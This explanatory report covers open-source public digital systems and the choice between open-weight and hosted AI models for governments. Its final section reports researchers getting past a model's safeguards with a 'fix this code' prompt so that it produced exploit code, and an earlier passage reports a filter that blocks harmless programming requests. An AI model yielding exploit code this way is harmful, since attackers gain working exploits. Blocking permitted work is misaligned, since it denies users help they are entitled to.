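# Open-source public digital systems and open AI models: adaptability, security risks and governance

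## What "open" means for standards, code and AI models

Digital public infrastructure consists of shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, that many public and private services run on. Many governments build these systems on open standards (published technical specifications that anyone may implement) and open-source software (whose licence lets anyone read, use, change and share the code). This lets them adapt the systems to local needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Some now add AI models with weights (the numbers learned in training) that anyone can download and change. All three are called "open", but what a government can do with each differs, and people still disagree about what the word means for AI models.

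The IIPP, a research institute at University College London, surveyed 210 countries for its *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report*. It found digital identity systems of this kind in at least 64 countries, payment systems in 97 and data exchange systems in 103. However, according to the World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026), 2.9 billion people have no digital ID for online transactions, and only 8 percent of lower-middle-income countries have payment systems that are both fast and inclusive.

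Suppose a woman applies for child benefit on her phone. She proves who she is through the national identity system. The benefits agency uses a data exchange system to ask the civil registry whether it has a record of the child's birth. When the agency approves the claim, it sends the money to her account through a payment system. Other organizations can reuse these systems. A bank can use the same identity check to open an account, and the tax office can send refunds through the same payment system. Such reuse is central to the World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Development*, which describes "foundational, digital building blocks designed for the public benefit".

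Standards in this example fix the format of the identity proof, the birth record and the payment message, so that programs from different firms can exchange them. Code checks the proof, finds the record and moves the money. The data are the records themselves, which stay private even if the code is open. A model might support the service by answering the woman's questions in her own language or reading a scanned certificate for a clerk.

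### What each kind of openness permits

An open standard lets a government change suppliers. If a registry exchanges records in a published format, the government can replace the firm that runs it without rebuilding every connected system, even if both firms keep their code secret. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) compares such standards to the thin waist of an hourglass, because a few shared formats and protocols support a wide range of uses. Choosing standards is also a political decision. The study *Digital public infrastructure* points out that a government that chooses them also decides who can take part in the digital economy.

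Open code lets programmers inspect and change how a product works internally. If a benefit has an income limit, for example, a line of the code compares the applicant's income with it. A programmer can find that line, check whether it matches the law, change it when the law changes and test the result, all without the original supplier's permission.

With open weights, a government can run a model on its own machines and train it further. But it can't look up a rule, such as an income limit, as it could in source code, because the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers and no single number encodes the rule.

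### How a model gets its weights

A language model has two parts. The architecture, written as ordinary code, sets out a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and they are random before training.

Training adjusts them. The training program takes a passage of text, hides what comes next, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave the correct token the probability *p*, the usual measure of its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The program then works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

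new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

The program repeats this over trillions of tokens for a large model. What the model learns about grammar, facts or manners is spread across its weights.

When someone runs the finished model, the weights stay fixed. The software turns the user's text into numbers, calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Running the model requires the weights, the code and a powerful enough computer, but not the training data, so a developer can release a working model without releasing the data. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a smaller set of examples, such as a ministry's past correspondence. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

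The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts AI models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel line by line, and anyone can rebuild the running program from its source. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, large language models often behave in ways that are hard to predict or explain, and even their makers struggle to repeat a training run reliably. A government that has a model's weights therefore learns about the model mostly by testing it. This is still valuable because the government can run its own tests as often as it likes on a version that doesn't change.

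### Degrees of openness in AI models

Developers can share some parts of a model and withhold others. The OECD's *AI openness* groups the parts into code, documentation and data (weights included), and reports that more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 were open-weight. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which others build. A government's position depends on which files it receives and on what the licence lets it do with them. Individual licences vary, but the usual pattern is this:

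| Degree of openness | What a government can inspect | What it can change | What it can keep | What it can redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service access only | The model's answers and any documents the developer publishes | Instructions and settings; further training only if the provider offers it | Its own prompts and results, but no copy of the model | Nothing of the model itself |
| Gated weights (the developer approves each applicant) | The weights, through its own tests | The model, by fine-tuning within the agreed terms | A local copy, for as long as the terms allow | Usually nothing; other agencies must apply for themselves |
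| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, through its own tests | The model, except for uses the licence rules out | A local copy, while it obeys the licence | Often the original and adapted versions, with the restrictions attached |
| Open weights, free licence | The weights, through its own tests | The model, for any purpose | A permanent copy | The original and adapted versions, to anyone |
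| Fully open, with data and code | The weights, the training code and the material the model learned from | Everything, including the data, followed by retraining from the start | A permanent copy of all parts | All parts, as far as the data licences allow |

The difference between a restrictive and a free licence is easy to miss because the download looks the same. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) compares two older models, GPT-J and BLOOM, both from grassroots research groups that published the weights. It classes GPT-J as open because its Apache 2.0 licence is approved by the Open Source Initiative. It classes BLOOM as "source-available" rather than open because its licence restricts certain uses.

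White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 percent of the models and 72 percent of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. A ministry that builds on one of these has no stated permission to use it. Even a familiar licence may not clearly cover a model's weights. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, that software licences such as Apache 2.0 were never meant for them, and that applying these licences to weights is an untested legal grey area. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, but asks for an explicit assurance that they are free to use.

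The right to run a model is also of no use to people who lack the means to run it. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, observes that a system under an open-source licence can remain out of reach for most people because the data, computing power and expertise it needs are concentrated elsewhere.

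### The definitions now in use

The Open Source Initiative's board approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition carries over four freedoms from software, which are to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms possible to exercise, it requires developers to release the weights and other parameters, and the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system. Developers need not publish all the training data, but they must supply "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

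Releasing only a model's weights does not meet this definition. When volunteers tested models of the time against it, Google's T5 and OLMo, from the research institute AI2, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required parts or had incompatible terms.

The Model Openness Framework, which came out of the Linux Foundation and its partners, separates two things that people tend to run together. White and colleagues use "completeness" for how many parts a developer releases, and "openness" for whether each part has a suitable open licence. They list 17 parts and sort releases into three classes:

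- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including test results and a summary of the data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

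A release qualifies for a class only if it includes every required part, and a restrictive licence on any required part disqualifies it. The exception is the training data in Class I, which may come under any licence or none. So even in this top class, a government may be able to read the data without having the right to share it.

The newest vocabulary comes from the G7's digital ministers, who adopted the non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). It defines four labels. "Weights Available AI" comes with the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" has the same contents under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except data that are legally or technically impossible to share. "Open Source AI with Open Data" removes that exception. The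 ministers also ask anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state at least which parts are available and whether restrictions apply, which may be more useful to a public buyer than the labels.

The three schemes differ on whether openness comes in degrees. The G7 treats it as a spectrum, as does the framework described in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, which a large group of researchers and companies developed. Under that framework, judging safety also requires looking at the filters and monitoring around the model. The Open Source Initiative insists on a threshold that a system either meets or does not. The reason given in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) is largely legal. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source AI from its duties, and an exemption needs a clear boundary. Both positions seem right for their purpose, since a regulator has to decide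 whether an exemption applies, while a ministry choosing a model needs to know exactly which parts it will get.

### The dispute over training data

Definitions of open AI differ most on whether the training data must be released. Suppose a hospital group trains a diagnostic model on patient records and releases the weights, all the code and a careful description of the records, which privacy law forbids it to share. The model is open-source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition, and its G7 label is also "Open Source AI" because the legal exception covers the withheld records. Under the Model Openness Framework it can reach Class II at best, since Class I requires the datasets. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) states that all the data must be open, so the model would not qualify under the Digital Public Goods Standard, a certification for open systems that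 serve development goals.

If the developer could lawfully publish its training data but withholds them from competitors, the model counts only as "Open Weights AI" under the G7 text. The Open Source Initiative's position is less clear. Its definition requires a full description of all the data and a list of where to obtain whatever is public or for sale. In its answers to common questions, the organisation goes further and says that developers must share any data that others may freely copy and reshare. The Open Source Initiative helped to draft the G7 text and, when comparing the two, named the G7's narrower exception for data as a difference from its own definition. The G7 glossary also says that information about training data "must should include" a list of items, which leaves it unclear whether the list is compulsory.

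The underlying question is what counts as a model's source code. For software, a developer must supply the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes. The Open Source Initiative argues that people who modify a trained model start from the weights and the training code, and do not necessarily go back to the original data. The volunteers who helped to write the definition rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modifying a model than the data. The Initiative adds that a strict rule on releasing training data would exclude open-source AI from medicine and other fields that rely on private data. European copyright law also lets developers train on some protected works that they may not redistribute. Under a strict rule, open-source AI would be limited to what people can train on open data alone, which the Initiative expects to be a tiny niche.

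Critics reject this definition. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) lists their main complaints, which are that the definition does not require open training data and that stretching "open source" to cover AI could make the term meaningless. *Open Source 2.0*, the announcement of a debate at the FOSDEM developers' conference, says the definition describes open-weight models more than open-source AI. That overstates the case, because the definition requires the full training code and a detailed account of the data, and most open-weight releases include neither.

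The critics have a stronger argument about the ability to study a model, since the Open Source Initiative itself accepts that training data matter for understanding one. A ministry can learn from a description that a model was trained on court records, but it can't search those records for errors or for material planted to corrupt the model. The fear that requiring open data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche has also weakened somewhat. The Open Source Initiative's own 2025 report points to AI2's models, trained entirely on open datasets, and to a growing supply of such data. A good description may be enough for a model that only helps clerks draft letters, but the case for demanding the data is stronger where a model influences who receives a benefit.

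The definition may still change. In Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026, the Open Source Initiative held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). The analyst firm RedMonk found no consensus on which licences should apply to data, or even on who should decide (*What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026*, 2026).

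## Deciding whether to build public systems on open code and standards

A government that needs an identity register or a payment system can buy a finished product, pay a firm to write one, or start from code that other countries already use. Shared open code has four claimed advantages. It costs less at the start because governments don't have to write the same program again. Programmers can adapt it to local laws, languages and institutions. Open standards let governments replace suppliers, and outsiders can check the code for mistakes. There is strong evidence that countries adapt open code, but less on savings, replacing suppliers and outside audits.

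### What shared code is worth

Economists have tried to measure how much money reuse saves. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou looked at private firms in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They took data on the open-source components in firms' products and websites, and estimated what it would cost to pay programmers to write each component from scratch. Writing every component once would cost about $4.15 billion. If each firm had to write its own copy of everything it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. In simplified form:

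value to users = sum over all components of (cost of writing the component × number of firms that use it)

The larger figure overstates the real saving, because without open code many firms would buy a commercial product or do without. The estimate also leaves out the work of fitting components together and keeping them up to date. The huge ratio between the two totals doesn't carry over to public systems, because a popular component can have many thousands of users, while a national identity platform has a dozen or so.

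In a 2021 study for the EU, Knut Blind and colleagues compared countries' economic output with the amount of open-source code that people there contributed. They estimated that open source added €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU economy in 2018, when firms there invested about €1 billion in it. But rich countries with many programmers may write more open code, so some of the contributions could be a result of higher output rather than a cause.

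Both estimates cover whole economies, but a ministry needs to know how much of its own spending would go on writing software. A study of a health system in Kenya provides more relevant evidence.

### DHIS2: health data

DHIS2 is open-source software for collecting and analysing health data, developed by the HISP Centre at the University of Oslo. Clinics typically enter totals, such as the month's malaria cases, and officials compare districts. The software can also track individual patients. According to DHIS2 (2026), 76 national governments use it and it touches the lives of 3.6 billion people. ClimaHealth's *HISP Centre at the University of Oslo (UiO)* explains an earlier figure of 3.2 billion as the number of people living in countries that use DHIS2, so the 3.6 billion is not a count of patients.

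Many countries have adapted the software, often by changing its settings or adding apps. The HISP Centre reports that more than 60 countries used it to track Covid cases or vaccinations, 13 use it for school data, and Malawi has turned it into an agricultural information system. Reuse was easier because these countries already had trained staff and working servers.

Kenya's national cancer registry runs on DHIS2. In *Determining the total cost of ownership and end user perception*, Nyaga, Melli and colleagues (2025) added up what the National Cancer Institute and five treatment centres in Nairobi spent on it in 2021 and 2022. The total was 43.2 million Kenyan shillings, roughly $380,000 at the time. Development accounted for about 9 percent, most of it for project management. Deployment, which includes equipment and training, accounted for 63 percent, and operation for 28 percent. The Institute's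 training courses alone made up almost a third of the total.

The small share spent on development is consistent with successful reuse. But the study doesn't compare the registry with a commercial one or one written from scratch, so it can't show how much Kenya saved. The figures are also approximate. Staff supplied them, the researchers didn't ask to see the accounts, and the Institute's chief executive co-wrote the study.

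DHIS2's main problem has been funding. The HISP Centre's funding began to fall in late 2024, and the Centre cut its core staff by 15 percent. In early 2025, the United States abruptly cut its aid. In an informal survey soon afterwards, the HISP Centre found that many project-funded systems had shut down, but all the national health systems were still online and run by local staff. This is useful evidence that local ownership helps a system survive the loss of foreign funding, although it comes from the organisation that develops the software.

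But local ownership takes years to build. In Guinea, which introduced DHIS2 for disease surveillance between 2015 and 2020, donors still paid the routine costs. *Implementation of DHIS2 for Disease Surveillance in Guinea* also describes difficulty securing electricity, internet access and skilled staff, and a long wait for the health ministry to approve a training partnership with a university.

### MOSIP: national identity

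India's national identity system, Aadhaar, was too specific to India for other countries to copy. The Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), which a university in Bangalore launched in 2018, grew out of India's experience with Aadhaar. Its modules enrol people, issue credentials and confirm identities, and a country can use some without the others. Biometric Update reports that MOSIP now holds more than 185 million identities across 14 national rollouts.

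A country can try the platform before committing itself. Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) describes a free pilot of three to four months with two or three thousand people, for which suppliers lend devices and software. Four of its case studies show what happened next:

| Country | What it changed | Timeline | Reach in early 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Built a population register for social benefits, separate from its national ID card | Agreement in August 2018, pilot from December 2021, nationwide in 2022 | More than 23 million people | Opening about 1,600 centres in eight months and training over 5,000 staff |
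| Ethiopia | Added the Amharic language and calendar | Lab tests in 2019–2020, then pilots with 5,000 and 100,000 people | More than 32 million people | Running the system while connecting it to 91 agencies |
| Uganda | Expanded each record from 10 fields to as many as 150, and added rules for citizens and foreign residents | Talks in 2022, agreement in May 2023, migration announced in 2026 | About 28 million records moved | Rescuing data from failing machines |
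| Sierra Leone | Adjusted forms and workflows, and took fingerprints from age five instead of 12 | Agreement in January 2023, followed by a pilot | Pilot complete, national switch still under way | Moving from a system that already covered 93 percent of people |

Uganda is the clearest example of why access to the code matters. Rosemary Kisembo, who heads its identity authority, told Biometric Update that the previous closed system was very good but became very difficult to change or expand once the supplier's contract ended. With MOSIP, her staff could write Uganda's constitutional rules on citizenship into a new module and add a manual check for applicants who fail the automatic one. In Sierra Leone, the complaint about the old system was its yearly licence fee.

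Even with new code, Uganda took about three months to copy the data to a temporary store because its old machines were so fragile. Kisembo also said that citizens' biggest complaint is how long they wait for their cards. She spoke of waits of 30 or 60 days, which she hopes to reduce to three or five.

MOSIP's core is cheap compared with a national rollout. Its central team has an annual budget of $5 million to $7 million, while the World Bank is funding a $350 million project to support Ethiopia's digital ID. All these accounts are good evidence that countries can adapt the code. But they come from officials who chose or run the systems, and none compares the full cost with that of a commercial product, so they are weak evidence that the code saves countries money.

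### X-Road: data exchange

X-Road is the software Estonian agencies use to request records from one another. In the child-benefit example, it would carry the benefits agency's request to the civil registry. Each organisation runs a gateway that signs and encrypts its messages and sends them directly to the other organisation's gateway, so the records never pass through a central database.

Estonia launched X-Road in 2001. In July 2026 it carried 374.9 million queries between 1,000 organisations, according to the National Capability Benchmark's *X-Road national data exchange layer*, which takes the figures from the Estonian authority that runs the system. e-Estonia's *X-road* says the system saves more than 1,345 years of working time annually. Any such figure depends on a guess about how long officials would have taken to find the same information by other means.

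X-Road, often cited as an example of what open source can do for a government, succeeded for about its first 14 years without an open licence. Estonia published the core code only in 2015 and 2016, according to *Estonia and Finland*. Before then, Estonia already had a common method of exchanging data and a law that forbids agencies to ask citizens for data that another agency already holds. The National Capability Benchmark attributes X-Road's success mainly to this law and describes it as the hardest part for other countries to copy.

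Opening X-Road's code mainly helped other countries. Finland adopted the software and developed it jointly with Estonia from 2015. In 2018 the two countries handed the work to a shared body, the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS). NIIS estimated that its first software development contracts would be worth €2.5 million over three years, a modest sum for two governments to share. The estimate doesn't include what each agency spends on connecting its own systems. Iceland later joined NIIS, and according to an interview published by OpenForum Europe, 20 more countries outside Europe use the software.

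Private businesses use X-Road less than its membership list suggests. Nortal, a software company, analysed traffic from December 2025 to May 2026 and found that 723 of the 1,083 members counted as companies, but many of these are public hospitals. Only about 4.6 percent of calls came from private businesses dealing with the state.

Ukraine also built its Diia app first and published the code later, in 2024. The app gives people digital documents and public services on their phones. In a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), acting digital minister Oleksandr Bornyakov reports that it has more than 23 million users and more than 70 services. In 2022, within days of Russia's full-scale invasion, the government added services for displaced people and financial aid. It could move that quickly because it could change its own software, which doesn't require publishing the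 code. The published code saves other countries some of the work of building a similar app, but the app is of little use without reliable registers behind it.

### Mojaloop: payments

Mojaloop is open-source software for instant payments between different providers, such as from a customer of one mobile-money company to a customer of another. When someone sends money, Mojaloop finds the recipient's provider, has the two sides agree on the terms and fees, and then confirms the transfer.

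Liberia, a country of 5.6 million people, launched a Mojaloop system called Pay Na-Na in December 2025. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes such software, reports that the project took 73 days, compared with the usual 12 to 24 months. The Mojaloop Foundation says it took 73 business days, which is more than three months. News Ghana's *Africa Launches 33 Instant Payment Systems as Liberia Sets 73-Day Record* dates the start of the work to November and the launch to 16 December, which matches neither count. The project was fast by any of these measures, but its initial scope was narrow. It mainly had to connect two mobile operators, with other institutions such as banks to follow.

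The Digital Public Goods Alliance says Liberia paid a fraction of what comparable projects cost, but gives no amount. It also credits the central bank with bringing the participants together. The experience of ThitsaWorks, the firm that installed the system, helped too. It had learned to use Mojaloop as a local partner in Myanmar, and is now helping to lead projects in four more countries, including Liberia. The 73 days therefore reflect an experienced team working with a cooperative central bank, and a country without either would probably take closer to the usual one or two years.

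### What a free licence does not solve

**Upkeep.** Yodahe Zemichael, who runs Ethiopia's identity programme, recommends MOSIP but warns that open source is "'free to license,' not 'free to run.'" A country needs its own technical team to deploy, secure and update the system. Somebody must also pay for the shared core. MOSIP depends mainly on philanthropic and development funding, and the Gates Foundation, a major funder, plans to scale back some of its related work by 2030. The DHIS2 project now asks for a voluntary yearly fee per system, from $5,000 for a public body in a low-income country to $30,000 in a rich one. The HISP Centre hopes that this fee and new paid services will cover a quarter of core development costs by 2027.

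Defenders of open code reply that commercial suppliers also shut down or drop products, and that their customers may then have no right to maintain the software themselves. Users of open code can share the cost of maintaining it, but this helps only if enough of them have the money and the programmers. The HISP Centre notes that OpenLMIS, an open-source system for tracking medical supplies, is falling out of use as donors withdraw.

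**Dependence on an integrator.** Most governments hire a systems integrator, a firm that installs the software, connects it to existing databases and often changes the code. A government that avoids depending on one supplier may therefore end up depending on another. Sri Lanka chose MOSIP partly to avoid lock-in, but India is helping to pay for the project on condition that the integrator be an Indian firm. A Sri Lankan company is to take over operations after the launch. Ethiopia did the integration itself, but Zemichael says that a dedicated integrator would have let his team concentrate on running the system.

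Open code lets another firm lawfully take over from a bad integrator, but the new firm must still learn what its predecessor changed, and poor documentation can make that almost as hard as starting again. Biometric Update profiles five countries and does not describe any of them as having replaced its integrator after launch, so the claim that open code makes integrators easier to replace remains largely untested. The evidence is better for equipment, where switching depends more on standards. Sierra Leone tried certified fingerprint devices from several makers in its pilot and can switch if one fails.

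Local changes to shared code make later updates harder to install. Suppose a country rewrites part of the code to handle its own citizenship rules, and the central team later fixes a security flaw in the same file. Installing the new file would erase the country's changes, so its programmers must combine the two versions and test the result. The work grows with every change and every missed update, and a busy team will be tempted to put it off.

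Adopters often fall behind new releases even when they haven't rewritten much of the code. MOSIP released a stable version with long-term support in 2022, but in 2026 Morocco had not moved to it and Ethiopia was still planning to. Morocco can't add secure face recognition until it does. The DHIS2 project provides security fixes only for its three latest versions. It made an exception when it found serious flaws in three older versions that let a logged-in user inject commands into the database. Even then, administrators needed to be running the final release of their old version to install the fix.

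The best way to limit drift from the shared code is to keep local changes in settings and separate modules, and to offer generally useful changes to the shared project. Commercial customers also postpone updates, so drift alone is no reason to prefer closed code. But a government that changes the code takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do.

An open identity system can still exclude people or enable surveillance. In Morocco, anyone who wants social benefits must first give biometric data to the MOSIP-based population register and then join a household register. Officials told Biometric Update that the household register then obtains data on each household's water, electricity and telephone use, and calculates a score that helps decide who qualifies. This may direct money to poorer families, but it also gives the state detailed information about people's private lives, and an error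 in the data could cause a family to lose its benefits.

The same technology can also include people. MOSIP cites a United Nations refugee agency publication on how 77,000 refugees and asylum-seekers in Addis Ababa gradually joined Ethiopia's ID system. Whether a system includes or excludes people depends mostly on the rules for enrolment, data sharing and appeals. Sri Lanka plans to accept physical cards alongside digital ones during a transition period, and to have a separate procedure for people with few documents. These measures are sensible, but Sri Lanka's system is too new for anyone to know whether they work.

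**Audits.** Open code makes it possible to check a system's rules, but outsiders can read only the shared version. MOSIP's licence requires people who pass on modified files to publish their changes. A government that only runs modified files on its own servers doesn't have to publish them, so it can keep its citizenship or eligibility rules secret. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source component, exposed governments and companies around the world to attack. Someone still has to pay auditors and give them access to the version in use.

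### When open code is the better choice

The case for open code is strongest when a mature project already does most of what a government needs and the remaining differences come from the country's own laws or institutions. A country that would have to rewrite most of the code gains little from reuse and will struggle to keep its version close to the shared one. The cheapest way to find out how much would need rewriting is a pilot with real local records, including damaged and incomplete ones. In Sierra Leone's pilot, half the records were new enrolments and half came from the old system.

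The government also needs permanent staff who can run the system and judge a contractor's work, and a budget that covers training and updates after donor funding ends. If it can't provide these, a commercial service that uses open standards may be safer than open code that nobody maintains. The government can still change suppliers later, as long as the contract guarantees it a complete copy of its data in a published format.

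If a government hires an integrator, the contract should require the integrator to hand over all modified code, documentation and passwords, and to train local staff. The government can test the handover before the final payment by asking a different team to install the system from the delivered files and run it on a copy of the data. If that team fails, the government still depends on the integrator, whatever the licence allows.

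An identity system also needs legal limits on who may see the data, and a way for people without the right documents or readable fingerprints to receive services. Both should be in place before enrolment begins, because once banks and benefit offices require the new ID, people who cannot get one have no other way to use their services.

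## Choosing between an open-weight model and a hosted closed model

A child benefit agency that wants an AI model to answer parents' questions could pay to use a closed model over the internet, pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, or download an open-weight model and run it on machines it owns or rents. Paying a company to host an open-weight model is usually cheapest for routine work. A closed model is worth its higher price when a task needs the best model available. Running a model itself costs the agency more unless use is heavy, so the main reasons to do it are to keep confidential data in-house and to guard against losing access.

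### Capability

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, estimated it was three to six months behind. DeepSeek's V4 model performed about as well as closed models that the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March 2026. In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released the weights of Kimi K3. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, describes its coding performance as close to that of the leading closed models.

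General model rankings are a poor guide to performance on a particular task. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 further on legal work and reported that the result beat the best US models on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model adapted from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Both companies were describing their own products, and both have engineering staff that many ministries lack. Still, these cases suggest that an adapted open-weight model can match a stronger general model on narrow tasks.

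Even businesses that can afford the best model rarely buy it. Nolan cites data from Ramp, which tracks its customers' AI spending. Claude Fable 5, which many considered the most advanced model on the market, made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic.

Many governments haven't settled which tasks need the best models, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo based on a June 2026 workshop. Answering questions about child benefit probably doesn't require one of the best models, as long as the model can consult the current rules. Finding security flaws in the payment system might, because an attacker may have a better model. An agency can test this by giving each candidate model a few hundred real questions from its files and having experienced staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

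### Privacy and control over changes

With a hosted model, whatever parents type goes to another company. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse. Storing the data in the agency's own country may not prevent foreign authorities from obtaining it. Rohozinski points out in *Sovereignty by Download* that the CLOUD Act gives US authorities legal reach over data held by American firms, wherever it is stored.

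If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can keep its questions there, and the model's developer, Chinese or not, doesn't receive them. But the CLOUD Act applies again if the agency rents its machines from an American cloud company, and if it uses a Chinese developer's own hosted service, its data goes to that developer.

The developer of a hosted model also decides when it changes. In June 2026 Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 that blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It sends blocked requests to an older model, so programmers may get answers from a model they didn't choose. Downloaded weights change only when the agency replaces them, but the agency has to provide filters and install better models itself.

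### What each option costs

Hosting companies charge by the token, usually per million. In English, a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Let *F* be the fixed monthly cost of running a model, including machines and staff, and *c* the extra cost of each million tokens, such as electricity. Let *p* be the price of a million tokens from a hosted service. If the agency uses *V* million tokens a month, running its own model costs *F* + *cV* and the hosted service costs *pV*. The two are equal when

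*V* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

Above that volume, running its own model is cheaper. If *p* is no higher than *c*, it never is.

Suppose the agency rents four H100s, a widely used AI chip. In mid-October 2026 customers were paying about $2.74 an hour for one, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Running all four for a month (730 hours) costs about $8,000. An assumed $4,000 for part of an engineer's time brings *F* to $12,000. The rent already covers electricity, so *c* is an assumed $0.10. The table compares this with three hosted models at the output prices that Gordon and Nolan reported in June and August. An answer of about 375 words uses 500 tokens.

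| Monthly use | Own model | Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $3.48 | GLM-5.3-Flash, at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 answers (50 million tokens) | $12,005 | $2,500 | $174 | $25 |
| 1 million answers (500 million tokens) | $12,050 | $25,000 | $1,740 | $250 |
| Tokens at which the agency's own model becomes cheaper | – | About 240 million | About 3.6 billion | 30 billion |

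Running its own model costs the agency almost five times as much as Fable 5 at 100,000 answers a month, but less than half as much at a million. If the rent were $3.53 an hour, the typical advertised price that month, the threshold would rise from 240 million to about 287 million tokens.

But four chips can't run a model as good as Fable 5. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) pairs Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025, with four chips of an older type. Moonshot's bigger Kimi K2 needs 16. At the October rent, 16 chips would cost about $32,000 a month, and with the same $4,000 for staff, the threshold against Fable 5 would triple to roughly 720 million tokens. A fairer comparison is with hosted models of similar quality, which are so cheap that the agency would have to process billions of tokens a month to save money by running its own model.

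One set of four chips might not be able to generate 3.6 billion tokens a month. The same cost analysis estimates that Qwen3-235B generates 400 tokens a second on four chips, or about 1.05 billion a month running continuously. At that speed, the agency would need several sets of chips and would pay rent on each, so it would never match DeepSeek's price.

A machine can process many more tokens per second when it handles many requests at once. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) calculates that a version of Meta's Llama costs $0.238 per million tokens on a fully used machine. A hosting company can come close to full use by combining the traffic of many customers, while the agency's machine would be mostly idle at night. For Mixtral, another open-weight model, the paper finds that hosted closed models stay cheaper until traffic reaches 1.5 to 2 requests a second, or about four to five million a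 month if traffic is steady. Smaller models that fit on one chip pay off at less than one request a second, but only if the organisation already has the chip.

Even cheap hardware takes a long time to pay for itself if it is used little. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines a $2,000 graphics card that can run small models. Compared with a cheap hosted service, the card would pay for itself in less than a year at 30 million tokens a day. At one million tokens a day, it would take 8,772 days, or about 24 years, long after the card became obsolete.

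The example leaves out hosted services' charges for input text, such as $0.15 per million tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. It also uses the developers' own prices, and a host in another country may charge more for the same model. Neither is likely to change the result for a small service. An agency with modest traffic that runs its own model is paying for privacy and control, and should budget accordingly.

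### How the United States cut off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

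Under US export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

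The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who described the bypass as a request to "fix this code" followed by a slow manual process.

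According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on rules for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can bring the restrictions back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

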